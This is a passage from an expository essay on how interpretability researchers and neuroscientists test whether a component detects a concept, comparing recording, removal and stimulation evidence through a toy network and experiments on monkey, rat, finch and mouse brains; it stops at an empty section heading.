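# What Evidence Shows That a Network Component Detects a Concept

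## What it means for a component to detect a concept

Artificial neural networks turn an input, such as a photograph or a product review, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the connections between units until the outputs are right, without a programmer deciding what each unit should do. Interpretability researchers then try to work out what the parts of the trained network do. They often report that a component detects a concept, which is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as a picture containing a dog or a review being hostile.

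Someone who claims that a unit detects negative sentiment may mean that it responds to negative text and not to other text. They may mean that the network uses this response, so that some of its behaviour would fail without it. Or they may mean that artificially activating the unit makes the network act as if the text were negative, whatever the text is. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, and a unit can pass one and fail the others.

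In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of about 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. Among its 4,096 units, they found one whose final value fell into two clusters, one for positive film reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on that single value classified reviews from the film site IMDB with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 values. They also found that holding the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews produced positive or negative reviews respectively, though the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

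The unit responds to sentiment, and setting its value changes what the network writes. It is less clear whether anything depends on the unit. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit's value from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the IMDB reviews and rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, on another set of film reviews. On that second set, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen units was usually more accurate than one using only the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues had taken the small gap in accuracy between using one unit and using all of them as a sign that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in that one unit. That is hard to maintain, since much of the same information is also in other units. These results don't show that the network could write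 reviews equally well without the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the classifier's inputs, not the network.

### Neurons, directions and features

An activation is the number that a part of the network takes on for a given input. The simplest part is a single neuron, or unit. We can also treat the activations of a whole layer as the coordinates of a point in space. Any direction in that space is then a candidate component too, and its activation is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* identifies one such direction for sentiment, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other.

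Researchers look past single neurons because many are polysemantic: they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Neuroscientists call a similar problem "mixed selectivity", as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note. Several neurons can also share one concept, so the match between neurons and concepts may be many-to-many, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) observes. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each pattern of activations from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, called an SAE feature, will correspond to one concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that good reconstruction shows only that the directions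 describe the activations well, and that another set might do so too.

### Selectivity, necessity and sufficiency

Selectivity is the degree to which a component responds to inputs with the concept and not to others. Researchers measure it by running labelled inputs through the network and recording activations, without changing the network. A component is necessary for a stated behaviour if removing it makes the network lose that behaviour or perform it worse. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when researchers activate the component or copy in its activation from another run, or if the behaviour survives when they remove other parts and keep the component.

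The behaviour must be stated because a unit could be necessary for labelling a review yet play no part in writing one. Necessity also depends on the test conditions. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that if an animal manages a task without some brain area, the area is dispensable under those conditions but may still matter under others. Calling a component "sufficient" does not mean that it could do the job with no network around it. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, remark that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient for a process has in mind a piece of DNA floating in a test tube.

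Some definitions combine several of these results. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) match a neuron to the concept "blue" if it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's outputs towards or away from blue-related concepts when researchers manipulate it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) says that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Suppose a sarcastic review leaves the sentiment unit at its positive value and the network then treats the review as praise. The unit's error would explain the network's error, and Harding wants an account of representation to cover such failures as well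 as successes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes the resulting claims less general. That dispute is about what counts as a representation, and an experimenter can mostly leave it open. Any all-in-one definition also has a practical problem, because a reader who sees the word "detects" can't tell which of the tests someone ran.

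### Two meanings of "necessary and sufficient"

In logic, necessary and sufficient conditions come from "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door. If I opened the door, I used the key. On the standard account, using the key is then a necessary condition for opening the door, and opening the door is a sufficient condition for having used the key.

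The same pattern fits a unit and a concept. "If the unit fires, the text is negative" makes firing sufficient for negativity. "If the text is negative, the unit fires" makes firing necessary for it. Both sentences describe selectivity, and each has a graded version:

precision = P(concept present | unit fires)

recall = P(unit fires | concept present)

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur on concept inputs, and recall is the share of concept inputs on which the unit fires. If both equal 1, firing is "necessary and sufficient" for negative sentiment in the sense that having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square. Researchers can establish this by observing the network, without intervening on it.

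The causal meaning links the unit's firing to the network's behaviour. Anderson and Sternberg, defending the phrase "necessary and sufficient" after two colleagues had urged biologists to drop it, explain that geneticists use it as shorthand for two kinds of experiment. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene stops the process, and sufficient if boosting the gene makes the process happen in excess, or at a time or place where it normally doesn't. A gene can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two genes can each do the same job, or necessary without being sufficient, as when a process needs several genes together.

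Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both meanings on the same neurons. They took 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored well on an automatic check. They first tested whether each neuron fires on all and only the inputs that fit its description. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the fitting inputs, and only half of their firings were on such inputs. They then tested whether the neurons pass the concept on to the output. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its value with the one it has for another year should change the answer to match that year. They found no evidence that the neurons passed on the concepts in this way. A unit could also pass the first test perfectly and still fail the second, as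 a very small network shows.

### A network with three units

Imagine a network that reads reviews and outputs 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. Two binary units, A and B, feed the output. Both are 1 on every negative review and 0 on every other review, so they are perfectly selective for negative reviews. A third unit, C, always has the same value as A and B but has no outgoing connections.

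Suppose the output is A AND B, where units A and B are both 1 on a negative review and both 0 on a neutral one. On a negative review the output is 1, and setting either unit to 0 changes it to 0. On a neutral review, setting only one unit to 1 leaves the output at 0, because the other unit is still 0.

If the output is A OR B, these results reverse. Setting A to 0 on a negative review changes nothing, because B keeps the output on. Setting A to 1 on a neutral review turns the output on. Changing C never affects the output.

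| Unit | Fires on all and only negative reviews | Negative review, unit set to 0 | Neutral review, unit set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, output is A AND B | Yes | Output falls to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| A or B, output is A OR B | Yes | Output stays at 1 | Output rises to 1 |
| C, under either rule | Yes | Output stays at 1 | Output stays at 0 |

The three kinds of evidence give different results for this network, even with no noise, ample data and correct procedures. Recordings can't distinguish C from A and B. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe C's counterpart in the brain, an area that picks up a signal by spillover from a neighbour but plays no part in processing it. A removal test distinguishes C from A under the AND rule but not under the OR rule, where removing either one has no effect. A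 restoration test distinguishes them only under the OR rule. A researcher who doesn't know the wiring therefore needs both tests.

The AND and OR cases come from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a network into another. They warn that a component can be necessary to maintain a behaviour without being sufficient to restore it, and vice versa. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines how this affects an automatic search that restores units one at a time and drops any whose restoration has no effect. Under AND, restoring A changes nothing, so the search drops A but leaves its restored value in place. Restoring B then switches the output on, so the search includes only B in the explanation. If the search had started with B, it would have included only A.

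Testing the two units together solves part of this problem. Under OR, setting both to 0 abolishes the output, and under AND, setting both to 1 produces it. But the result then describes the pair rather than either unit alone. Anderson and Sternberg make the same point about experiments on populations of neurons, where the neurons that matter when researchers silence the group may differ from those that matter when they stimulate it.

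Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the OR case to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the bottle would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither throw caused the bottle to break. Mueller recommends silencing a component where it is active and activating it where it is inactive, and counting it as a cause if either change has an effect.

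It is uncertain how often real networks behave like this. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the OR gate to "backup heads" in language models, which take over when researchers disable the part that normally does the work. The takeover tends to be incomplete, making up about 70% of the loss in one study they cite, so the removal still has a visible effect. Mueller adds that when parts of a network have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, and each is measurable. As of 2024, he notes, nobody had shown a large language model with a true OR, in which several components are active together and any one of them would be enough. The toy network is therefore an extreme case, but milder versions seem likely wherever components overlap in what they do. In those cases, a removal test would understate a component's role without hiding it completely.

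A unit can also be necessary without being selective. If we add a unit D that is 1 for every review and make the output A AND D, then setting D to 0 always makes the output 0, even though D carries no information about sentiment. Anderson and Sternberg compare genes of this sort to petrol, because a car won't move without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

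The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. At the level of association, the question is whether low values of the sentiment unit go together with negative reviews. At the level of intervention, it is whether the network writes more negative reviews when researchers set the unit to −1. At the counterfactual level, it is whether the network, having written a particular glowing review with the unit at +1, would have written a complaint if the unit had been at −1 and everything else had been the same. Evidence from one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. Perfect selectivity does not establish what an intervention would do, as unit C shows, and an average effect over many reviews does not establish what would have happened with any one of them. Mueller uses "counterfactual" more broadly, for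 any activation the component would not have taken on that input without interference. In that sense, every removal experiment is counterfactual.

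## Recording, lesion and stimulation: the three kinds of evidence in neuroscience

Neuroscientists study selectivity by recording from neurons, necessity by destroying or silencing tissue, and sufficiency by making neurons fire artificially. In the late 1980s and 1990s, a group of researchers did all three in the middle temporal area (MT), a small region of the monkey visual cortex, using the same task for each.

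More than 90% of the neurons in MT are direction-selective. Each covers a limited part of the view, its receptive field, and fires most when something there moves in one direction, its preferred direction. It fires much less for motion in the opposite direction, its null direction. Neighbouring neurons have similar preferred directions and form columns. Monkeys may see motion by means of these neurons, but Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) remark in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* that the evidence for such links between neurons and perception was generally indirect.

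In their task, a monkey looked at a fixed point while a cloud of dots appeared elsewhere on the screen for one or two seconds. Some dots moved together in one direction, and the rest appeared at random positions. The dots then vanished and two lights came on, one for each of two opposite directions. The monkey gave its answer by looking at one of the lights, and a correct answer earned it a drink. The share of dots moving together is called the coherence. The researchers fitted the monkey's accuracy at each coherence c with the curve

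p(c) = 1 − ½ exp[−(c/α)^β]

At zero coherence this gives ½, the accuracy expected from guessing. At c = α it gives 1 − 1/(2e), or about 82% correct, and the researchers called this coherence the monkey's threshold. The parameter β sets how steeply accuracy rises with coherence.

### Recording: what single neurons could tell an observer

Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, recorded from 216 MT neurons in three monkeys during the task. They adjusted the position, size, speed and direction of the motion to suit each neuron, then calculated how well an observer could have judged the direction from that neuron's spikes, which are brief electrical pulses.

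Their imaginary observer compares the neuron with an "antineuron", which is identical except that it prefers the opposite direction, and picks the direction preferred by whichever fired more. The researchers used the neuron's own responses to motion opposite its preferred direction (null motion) as the antineuron's responses, so the observer's accuracy is the probability that a response to preferred motion exceeds a response to null motion. For one neuron, this was 99% at 12.8% coherence and 51% at 0.8% coherence.

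That neuron's threshold was 4.4%, against 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. Across all 216 neurons, the neuron's threshold was on average 1.19 times the monkey's, and in 109 cases the neuron's and monkey's results were statistically indistinguishable. Earlier studies of other visual abilities had mostly found that only the best neurons came close to the animal's performance. The results may differ partly because Britten and colleagues tailored the task to each neuron and tested neuron and monkey together. The neurons matched the monkeys mainly on average, and the two thresholds correlated at only 0.29 across experiments.

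So a typical MT neuron carries enough information to do the task about as well as the monkey does, but this doesn't show that the monkey uses that information. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, point out that some neurons may carry information that later stages of processing ignore. For instance, some visual neurons respond consistently to a kind of mismatched image pair, with one image shown to each eye, even though the viewer sees no coherent depth.

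### Choice probability

A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and near threshold so does the monkey's answer. If the monkey relies on the neuron, the two should vary together. Britten, Newsome and colleagues, in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, devised a measure of this called choice probability. Take all the trials with one particular stimulus. Draw one at random from those on which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, and another from those on which it chose the null direction. Then

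choice probability = P(more spikes on the preferred-choice trial than on the null-choice trial)

A value of 0.5 means that the spikes say nothing about the answer. A value of 1 means that someone who saw only the two spike counts could always tell which trial led to which answer. The calculation is the same as for the antineuron, but it compares trials with different answers instead of trials with different stimuli. (Confusingly, the 1990 paper uses "choice probability" for the antineuron score.)

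Choice probability averaged about 0.55 over 299 neurons in four monkeys. Neurons fired about 7% more, on average, when the monkey went on to choose their preferred direction. This held even at zero coherence, where there was no correct answer. One neuron reached 0.78 in that condition. About a quarter of the neurons individually had values that differed reliably from 0.5, and the great majority of those were above it. We should expect a weak link spread over many neurons if the monkey's answer depends on a pool of them, as Britten and colleagues conclude.

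They also tested several less interesting explanations. Random dots differ from trial to trial, so a chance excess of preferred motion might have influenced both the neuron's firing and the monkey's answer. But showing exactly the same dots every time did not detectably change the choice probability. When they moved the dots out of the receptive fields of 33 neurons, so that those neurons could not help with the task, the average choice probability fell slightly below 0.5. Finally, the decision might have influenced the neuron rather than the reverse. The difference in firing should then have built up slowly as the monkey decided, but it appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed constant. There was no difference before the dots appeared.

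The timing makes feedback from a finished decision unlikely, but it does not show that any particular neuron influenced the answer. A neuron can have a high choice probability merely because its random fluctuations are correlated with those of neurons that did influence it. If we added noise to the toy network of the previous section, the disconnected unit C would share the choice probability of the units it copies. Choice probability therefore measures only association, and showing that a neuron influenced the answer requires an intervention.

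### Lesions, and the difference between permissive and instructive roles

Newsome and Paré (1988) injected ibotenic acid, a nerve poison, into MT on one side of the brain, aiming for the spot that corresponded to where the dots would appear. One injection usually destroyed two to three square millimetres of cortex. Newsome and colleagues report that the monkey's threshold the next day was three to eight times its earlier level.

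The threshold did not change on the other side of the view, which the undamaged half of the brain handles, so the monkey had not simply become tired or lost interest in the drink. In the part of the view where its motion threshold had risen, it could still report the orientation of stationary stripes at the same faint contrasts as before. A second monkey showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the lesion's effect was specific, because it impaired judgements of motion but not of orientation.

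The impairment was partial and, in these animals, temporary. With a raised threshold, a monkey could still do the task if enough dots moved together, and with daily practice it returned to its old level within a week. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side. Its threshold remained raised permanently, though by less than in the first week, so some of the recovery must have come from outside MT. Newsome and colleagues therefore call MT necessary for "optimal performance" on the task, a more careful claim than calling it necessary for seeing motion.

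Even such a specific deficit doesn't show what MT had been supplying. Newsome and colleagues consider the extreme possibility that MT provides only a steady, unspecific drive to another area, which carries the signals about direction. Biologists would call such a role permissive. As Anderson and Sternberg use the term, a permissive gene is necessary for a process, but increasing its activity does not speed up or strengthen the process. Their example was the petrol in a car. An instructive component controls how the process goes, as the accelerator does when pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The gearbox is also instructive, although it changes the car's output in steps.

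A car won't run without petrol, an accelerator or a gearbox, so removing them one at a time wouldn't show how their roles differ. To tell them apart, we have to turn each one up and see what happens, which researchers did for MT by stimulating it.

### Stimulation: pushing the answer one way

In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) passed a weak current through an electrode in MT on a random half of the trials, while the dots were on the screen. Neurons with similar preferred directions sit together, so the researchers could hope to activate mainly neurons that favoured one direction. If the monkey's judgement depends on those neurons, its answers should shift towards that direction.

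They did this at 62 sites in three monkeys. At 30 of them the current shifted the monkey's answers by a statistically significant amount, and at 29 of those 30 the shift was towards the preferred direction of the stimulated neurons. At one site the current had the same effect on the answers as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and at another site it had the same effect as adding 20.1%.

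Unspecific drive would not explain this bias, because it would not consistently favour the preferred direction of the neurons at the stimulated site. In one case, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them pushed the answers in opposite directions. The monkey answered by looking at a light, but two findings count against the explanation that the current acted on its eye movements. The bias followed the neurons' motion preference even though the positions of the lights varied widely between experiments, and it shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the neurons' receptive field. In a later version of the task, monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulation sped up answers in the preferred direction and slowed answers in the opposite one. This fits the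 idea that the current adds evidence for one side of a decision.

*Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) offers a partial explanation for the 32 sites where stimulation had no significant effect. Many MT neurons are selective for depth as well as direction. They respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images. DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 strongly direction-selective sites in three monkeys. In two of the monkeys, stimulation produced large biases at sites with little depth selectivity and small biases or none at strongly depth-selective sites. The correlation between depth selectivity and the size of the bias was −0.69 in one animal and −0.52 in the other. In the third monkey, the correlation was close to zero, and stimulating either kind of site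 could shift its answers.

The depth-selective sites did not seem to carry worse information about direction. In a large set of separate recordings, selectivity for depth and selectivity for direction were unrelated. DeAngelis and Newsome think two of the animals relied mostly on neurons that weren't selective for depth, while the third used both kinds, which may be why it had the lowest threshold. One of the first two also learned to judge depth instead of direction. In that task the pattern reversed, and stimulation had its largest effects at the depth-selective sites.

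In two monkeys, activating neurons that were strongly selective for direction had little or no effect on direction judgements, even though the neurons were in an area those judgements depend on. In the third monkey, activating neurons with the same kind of selectivity did affect the judgements. Recording the neurons' responses would not have revealed this difference in their roles.

Together, the MT experiments strongly support a limited claim. Recording showed that the neurons carry the information the task requires, and choice probability showed that fluctuations in their activity correlate with the monkey's answers. The lesions showed that performance suffers without the area, and stimulation showed that changing the activity changes the answers in the predicted direction. Newsome and colleagues conclude that judgements in this task rest "in part" on direction-selective MT neurons. They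 add that the results don't imply that most motion perception works this way, since they chose a stimulus that suits MT neurons and gives other mechanisms as little information as possible.

### Concept cells: selectivity almost alone

Evidence about the human brain is rarely so complete. Researchers can put electrodes inside it only when a patient needs them for medical reasons, such as finding where epileptic seizures begin. Cicmil and Krug note that clinical needs then determine which regions researchers can test and how long they have.

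Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded from patients of this kind and reported single neurons that responded to different pictures of the same person or landmark. These neurons are now widely called concept cells, and the most famous one responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Almost all the evidence that this neuron detects Jennifer Aniston is evidence of selectivity. Nobody removed the cell to see whether the patient could still recognise her, or activated it to see whether the patient would think of her.

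Even the cell's selectivity is less certain than it looks. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) point out in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* that the participant saw only about 100 images. They cite a later estimate that between 50 and 150 other images would also have activated the cell.

A test with 100 images could easily miss other people and things that make the cell fire. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can recognise 10,000 people and things, and that 100 of these besides Aniston drive the cell. A random picture then has about a 1% chance of making it fire. The chance that 100 random pictures all fail to do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the cell could easily look perfectly selective in the experiment. Yet if all 10,000 came up equally often, only about one firing in a hundred would be a response to Aniston, which means that a cell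 with a precision of about 1% could appear to have a precision of 100%.

Firing for 101 things out of 10,000 is still very selective compared with most neurons, and responding to quite different pictures of one person is a real finding. But the recordings support the claim that the cell responds to very few things, one of which is Jennifer Aniston, much better than the claim that it detects Jennifer Aniston.

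Stimulation evidence sometimes comes from human patients too. Cicmil and Krug describe a patient whose surgeons had placed an electrode over a region that responds to colour. Current through the electrode made the patient see a "blue, purple colour", and recordings from the same electrode showed the largest response to blue-purple. The evidence for selectivity and the evidence for sufficiency therefore point to the same colour, though both concern the volume of tissue under the electrode and not a single cell.

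Artificial networks should be easier to study than brains, since researchers can show them as many inputs as they like and intervene on any unit. Gale and colleagues trained small networks on a simple sorting task so that they could test each unit on every pattern in the task. Researchers can't test every possible input to a network that takes in photographs or ordinary text, so they still have to decide which inputs are enough.

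Anderson and Sternberg give an example of how correlations alone can mislead researchers. People who studied the body's daily rhythms spent years on genes and proteins whose levels rose and fell with the time of day. Many of these only reflected the state of the body's internal clock and did not drive it. Progress on the clock itself came when Konopka and Benzer found a gene central to its working in 1971.

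### The quarrel over "necessary" and "sufficient"

By the 2010s, biologists routinely summed up experiments like those on MT by calling a set of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) urged biologists to drop the phrase, partly because it means something else in logic, as the previous section explained. They also objected that "sufficient", read literally, implies that nothing else is required, which is never true of a gene or a neuron. They proposed "indispensable" for a component whose loss abolishes a behaviour, and "inducing" for one whose activation brings the behaviour about.

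Anderson and Sternberg use "necessary" and "sufficient" as shorthand for the results of loss-of-function and gain-of-function experiments, and they reply that swapping in synonyms changes nothing of substance. They seem to be right, at least among people who know the shorthand. "Indispensable" is no clearer than "necessary" about which conditions the experimenter tested. "Inducing" does have an advantage over "sufficient", because it suggests that the component triggers an effect but not that it could produce the effect alone.

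The Yoshiharas also worried that a finding of necessity may mean very little. If an animal loses the neurons that control its legs and becomes less aggressive, it may simply be less energetic, and we would learn nothing about aggression. Anderson and Sternberg accept that this can happen, but they see it as a reason for more experiments, including the gain-of-function tests that separate permissive from instructive roles. The MT researchers addressed the same worry by testing a second visual task after the lesion, and by stimulating MT as well as lesioning it.

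The two sides come closest to agreeing about experiments on groups of neurons, where silencing and activation may work through different members of the group. In the fruit fly, a single pair of neurons controls feeding. Anderson and Sternberg observe that even with only two neurons, activating one might be enough to start feeding, while preventing feeding might require silencing both. They recommend saying that neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population".

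The MT results need the same qualification. The recordings came from single neurons, but the lesions covered square millimetres of cortex, and the current activated clusters of cells around the tip of an electrode. No experiment showed that any one MT neuron was necessary for the monkey's judgement or could change it. It would be surprising if one were necessary, since each neuron's firing correlates only weakly with the monkey's answer. The word "sufficient" also changes meaning in this work. Newsome and colleagues apply it to the recordings when they describe the information in MT neurons as "sufficient to account for" the monkey's performance. This means that the neurons carry enough information, which would be true even if the rest of the brain did not use that information.

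Grace Lindsay raises a different objection in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*. When researchers say that a brainstem structure is sufficient for a mouse's cries, they take working lungs and vocal cords for granted. Lindsay argues that they also assume a great deal about the rest of the brain, usually without knowing what. For example, chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit behaves. Activating one area may cause a behaviour today but not when the circuits downstream are in another state. Many conditions are sufficient for the behaviour only in combination. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups can then reach opposite conclusions about the same neurons without either having made a mistake.

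Sufficiency is "always a conditional claim", as Lindsay puts it, and the stimulation experiments in MT are a good example. The current changed the answers of monkeys that had trained for months, had to choose between two opposite directions, and saw dots in the appropriate part of their view. When the dots were elsewhere, the same current at the same site had little or no effect. Newsome and colleagues report varying only the position of the dots, so their results don't show how much the other two conditions mattered.

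Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, thinks even a complete set of such results would explain very little. An experimenter who triggers a behaviour by activating a circuit has reproduced it in one artificial setting, and the behaviour may not normally arise that way. Lindsay would like researchers to use perturbations to build models of the whole process instead of treating "necessary and sufficient" as the goal. Anderson and Sternberg call these experiments "a critical first step, not a solution", valuable because they show researchers where to look.

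## Brain experiments in which one kind of evidence misled

Recordings, lesions and stimulation gave consistent results in MT. Elsewhere in the brain their results often conflict, and a researcher who had run only one of the experiments could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Neurons that track a decision it may not need

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is part of the parietal cortex. While a monkey judges which way dots are moving, an LIP neuron's firing gradually rises if the monkey is about to look at a target in the part of the view that the neuron responds to, and falls if it is about to look at the other target. The change is steeper when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of evidence, and a popular model held that LIP neurons add up the motion signals from MT until the monkey reaches a decision.

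*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in two monkeys. Activity in LIP neurons predicted the monkeys' answers much better than activity in MT neurons did, with an average choice probability of 0.70 against 0.54. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours, and confirmed the silencing with nearby electrodes. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and did not shift the answers towards either side.

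The drug did affect LIP. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate. Katz and colleagues also checked whether other areas were compensating. Performance on the motion task did not start badly and then improve, within a session or over many sessions. Putting both targets on the affected side, so that the other half of the brain could compensate less, made no clear difference. They suggested that the decision signals in LIP might be feedback from other areas or a result of long training, but allowed that LIP might contribute alongside areas that could support the task without it.

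Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, argued that compensation had hidden LIP's role. They trained two monkeys to judge moving dots and two to judge which of two flashes came first. They silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP as Katz and colleagues had, and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. In the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys at first got only about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other side.

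In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. The silenced neurons stayed silent, so other neurons must have compensated, but the experiment could not show which ones. The recovery seemed specific to the task, because two monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment. Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that neurons can help cause a behavior without being necessary for it.

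Such fading could explain why an average over whole sessions shows no effect. It does not fully explain the earlier result, because Katz and colleagues had also tracked accuracy and bias through each session and found no early dip. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections spared enough relevant neurons to weaken the effect and speed up the compensation. They also suggest that the monkeys in the earlier experiment had less reason to add up evidence over time because the motion was conspicuous.

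The reply is good evidence that LIP influences the monkey's answer, but weaker evidence that LIP adds up the evidence. Silencing LIP consistently biased the monkeys against one side, while its effect on sensitivity varied between animals. A monkey that tends to neglect one side would show the same bias even if another area did the adding up. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that silencing LIP in one half of the brain should mainly cause a bias, since the intact LIP on the other side carries evidence for both answers. That is plausible, but it means that we would expect a bias whether or not LIP adds up the evidence.

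### Skills that survived lesions but not silencing

Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, the rats performed far worse, which made the motor cortex seem necessary for the skill.

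An accident led the researchers to doubt this, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the damaged part permanently. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly without having practised since. Other rats with motor cortex lesions also kept the skill.

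Otchy and colleagues looked for the explanation in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang much as before. When they silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs lost their normal structure and resembled those of birds without an HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

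The researchers suspected that HVC stopped working properly because it had suddenly lost its input from Nif. To test this, they destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the targeted Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after a little over an hour, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Birds that had lost more of Nif showed larger initial changes in HVC activity.

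A simulation showed how HVC might recover without practice. In the model, HVC is a chain of neuron groups, each of which sets off the next, with some extra input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, and activity slowed or stopped partway along the chain. When the simulated neurons adjusted their thresholds to restore their usual firing rates, activity reached the end of the chain again. The real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

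They conclude that Nif's role in adult song is permissive, meaning that HVC normally needs Nif's input to keep working, but the input does not supply the song. A bird cannot sing properly when Nif suddenly falls silent, but this does not show that Nif stores or computes the song. The bird's recovery does not show that Nif is useless either, since young birds need it to learn songs by imitation, just as rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task.

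### Could the lesions be the misleading evidence?

Recovery after a lesion could also mean that the lost area did the job and another area has since taken over. Otchy and colleagues reply that relearning takes practice, and their animals recovered their individual movements and songs without practicing. This reply is stronger for the finches than for the rats, because the researchers watched HVC recover in the finches, but nobody had yet worked out which circuits produced the rats' lever presses. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) object more generally that recovery cannot prove an area's role was merely permissive, because the brain is so adaptable.

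Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a test to separate the two explanations. Their mice had to detect faint patterns, and the area in question was V1, the primary visual cortex. The researchers made its neurons sensitive to light so that they could silence them by shining light on the brain, a technique called optogenetics. They silenced V1 in three stages:

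1. On a third of the trials, which made the mice much worse at detecting the patterns on those trials.
2. Throughout every session for six days. On the first full day, the mice already did about as well as they had with V1 working.
3. On a third of the trials again, which brought the impairment back.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on V1 for this task and can switch to another route when it is unavailable. Silencing V1 briefly at the end still hurt performance, though it should have done little harm if the areas that receive V1's signals had adjusted to working without them. Those areas might have lost the adjustment between sessions, when V1 was active, but then the mice should have started each day of continuous silencing badly, and they did not.

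This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence for compensation. In recordings, continuous light reduced V1's firing by about 76%, so the mice might have learned to use V1's remaining activity instead of another area. Even so, the results show why we should not automatically trust lesions over temporary silencing. Both Nif and V1 seemed important when researchers silenced them briefly, and animals largely recovered after losing either one, but the best explanation differs between the two.

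### Two structures that can cover for each other

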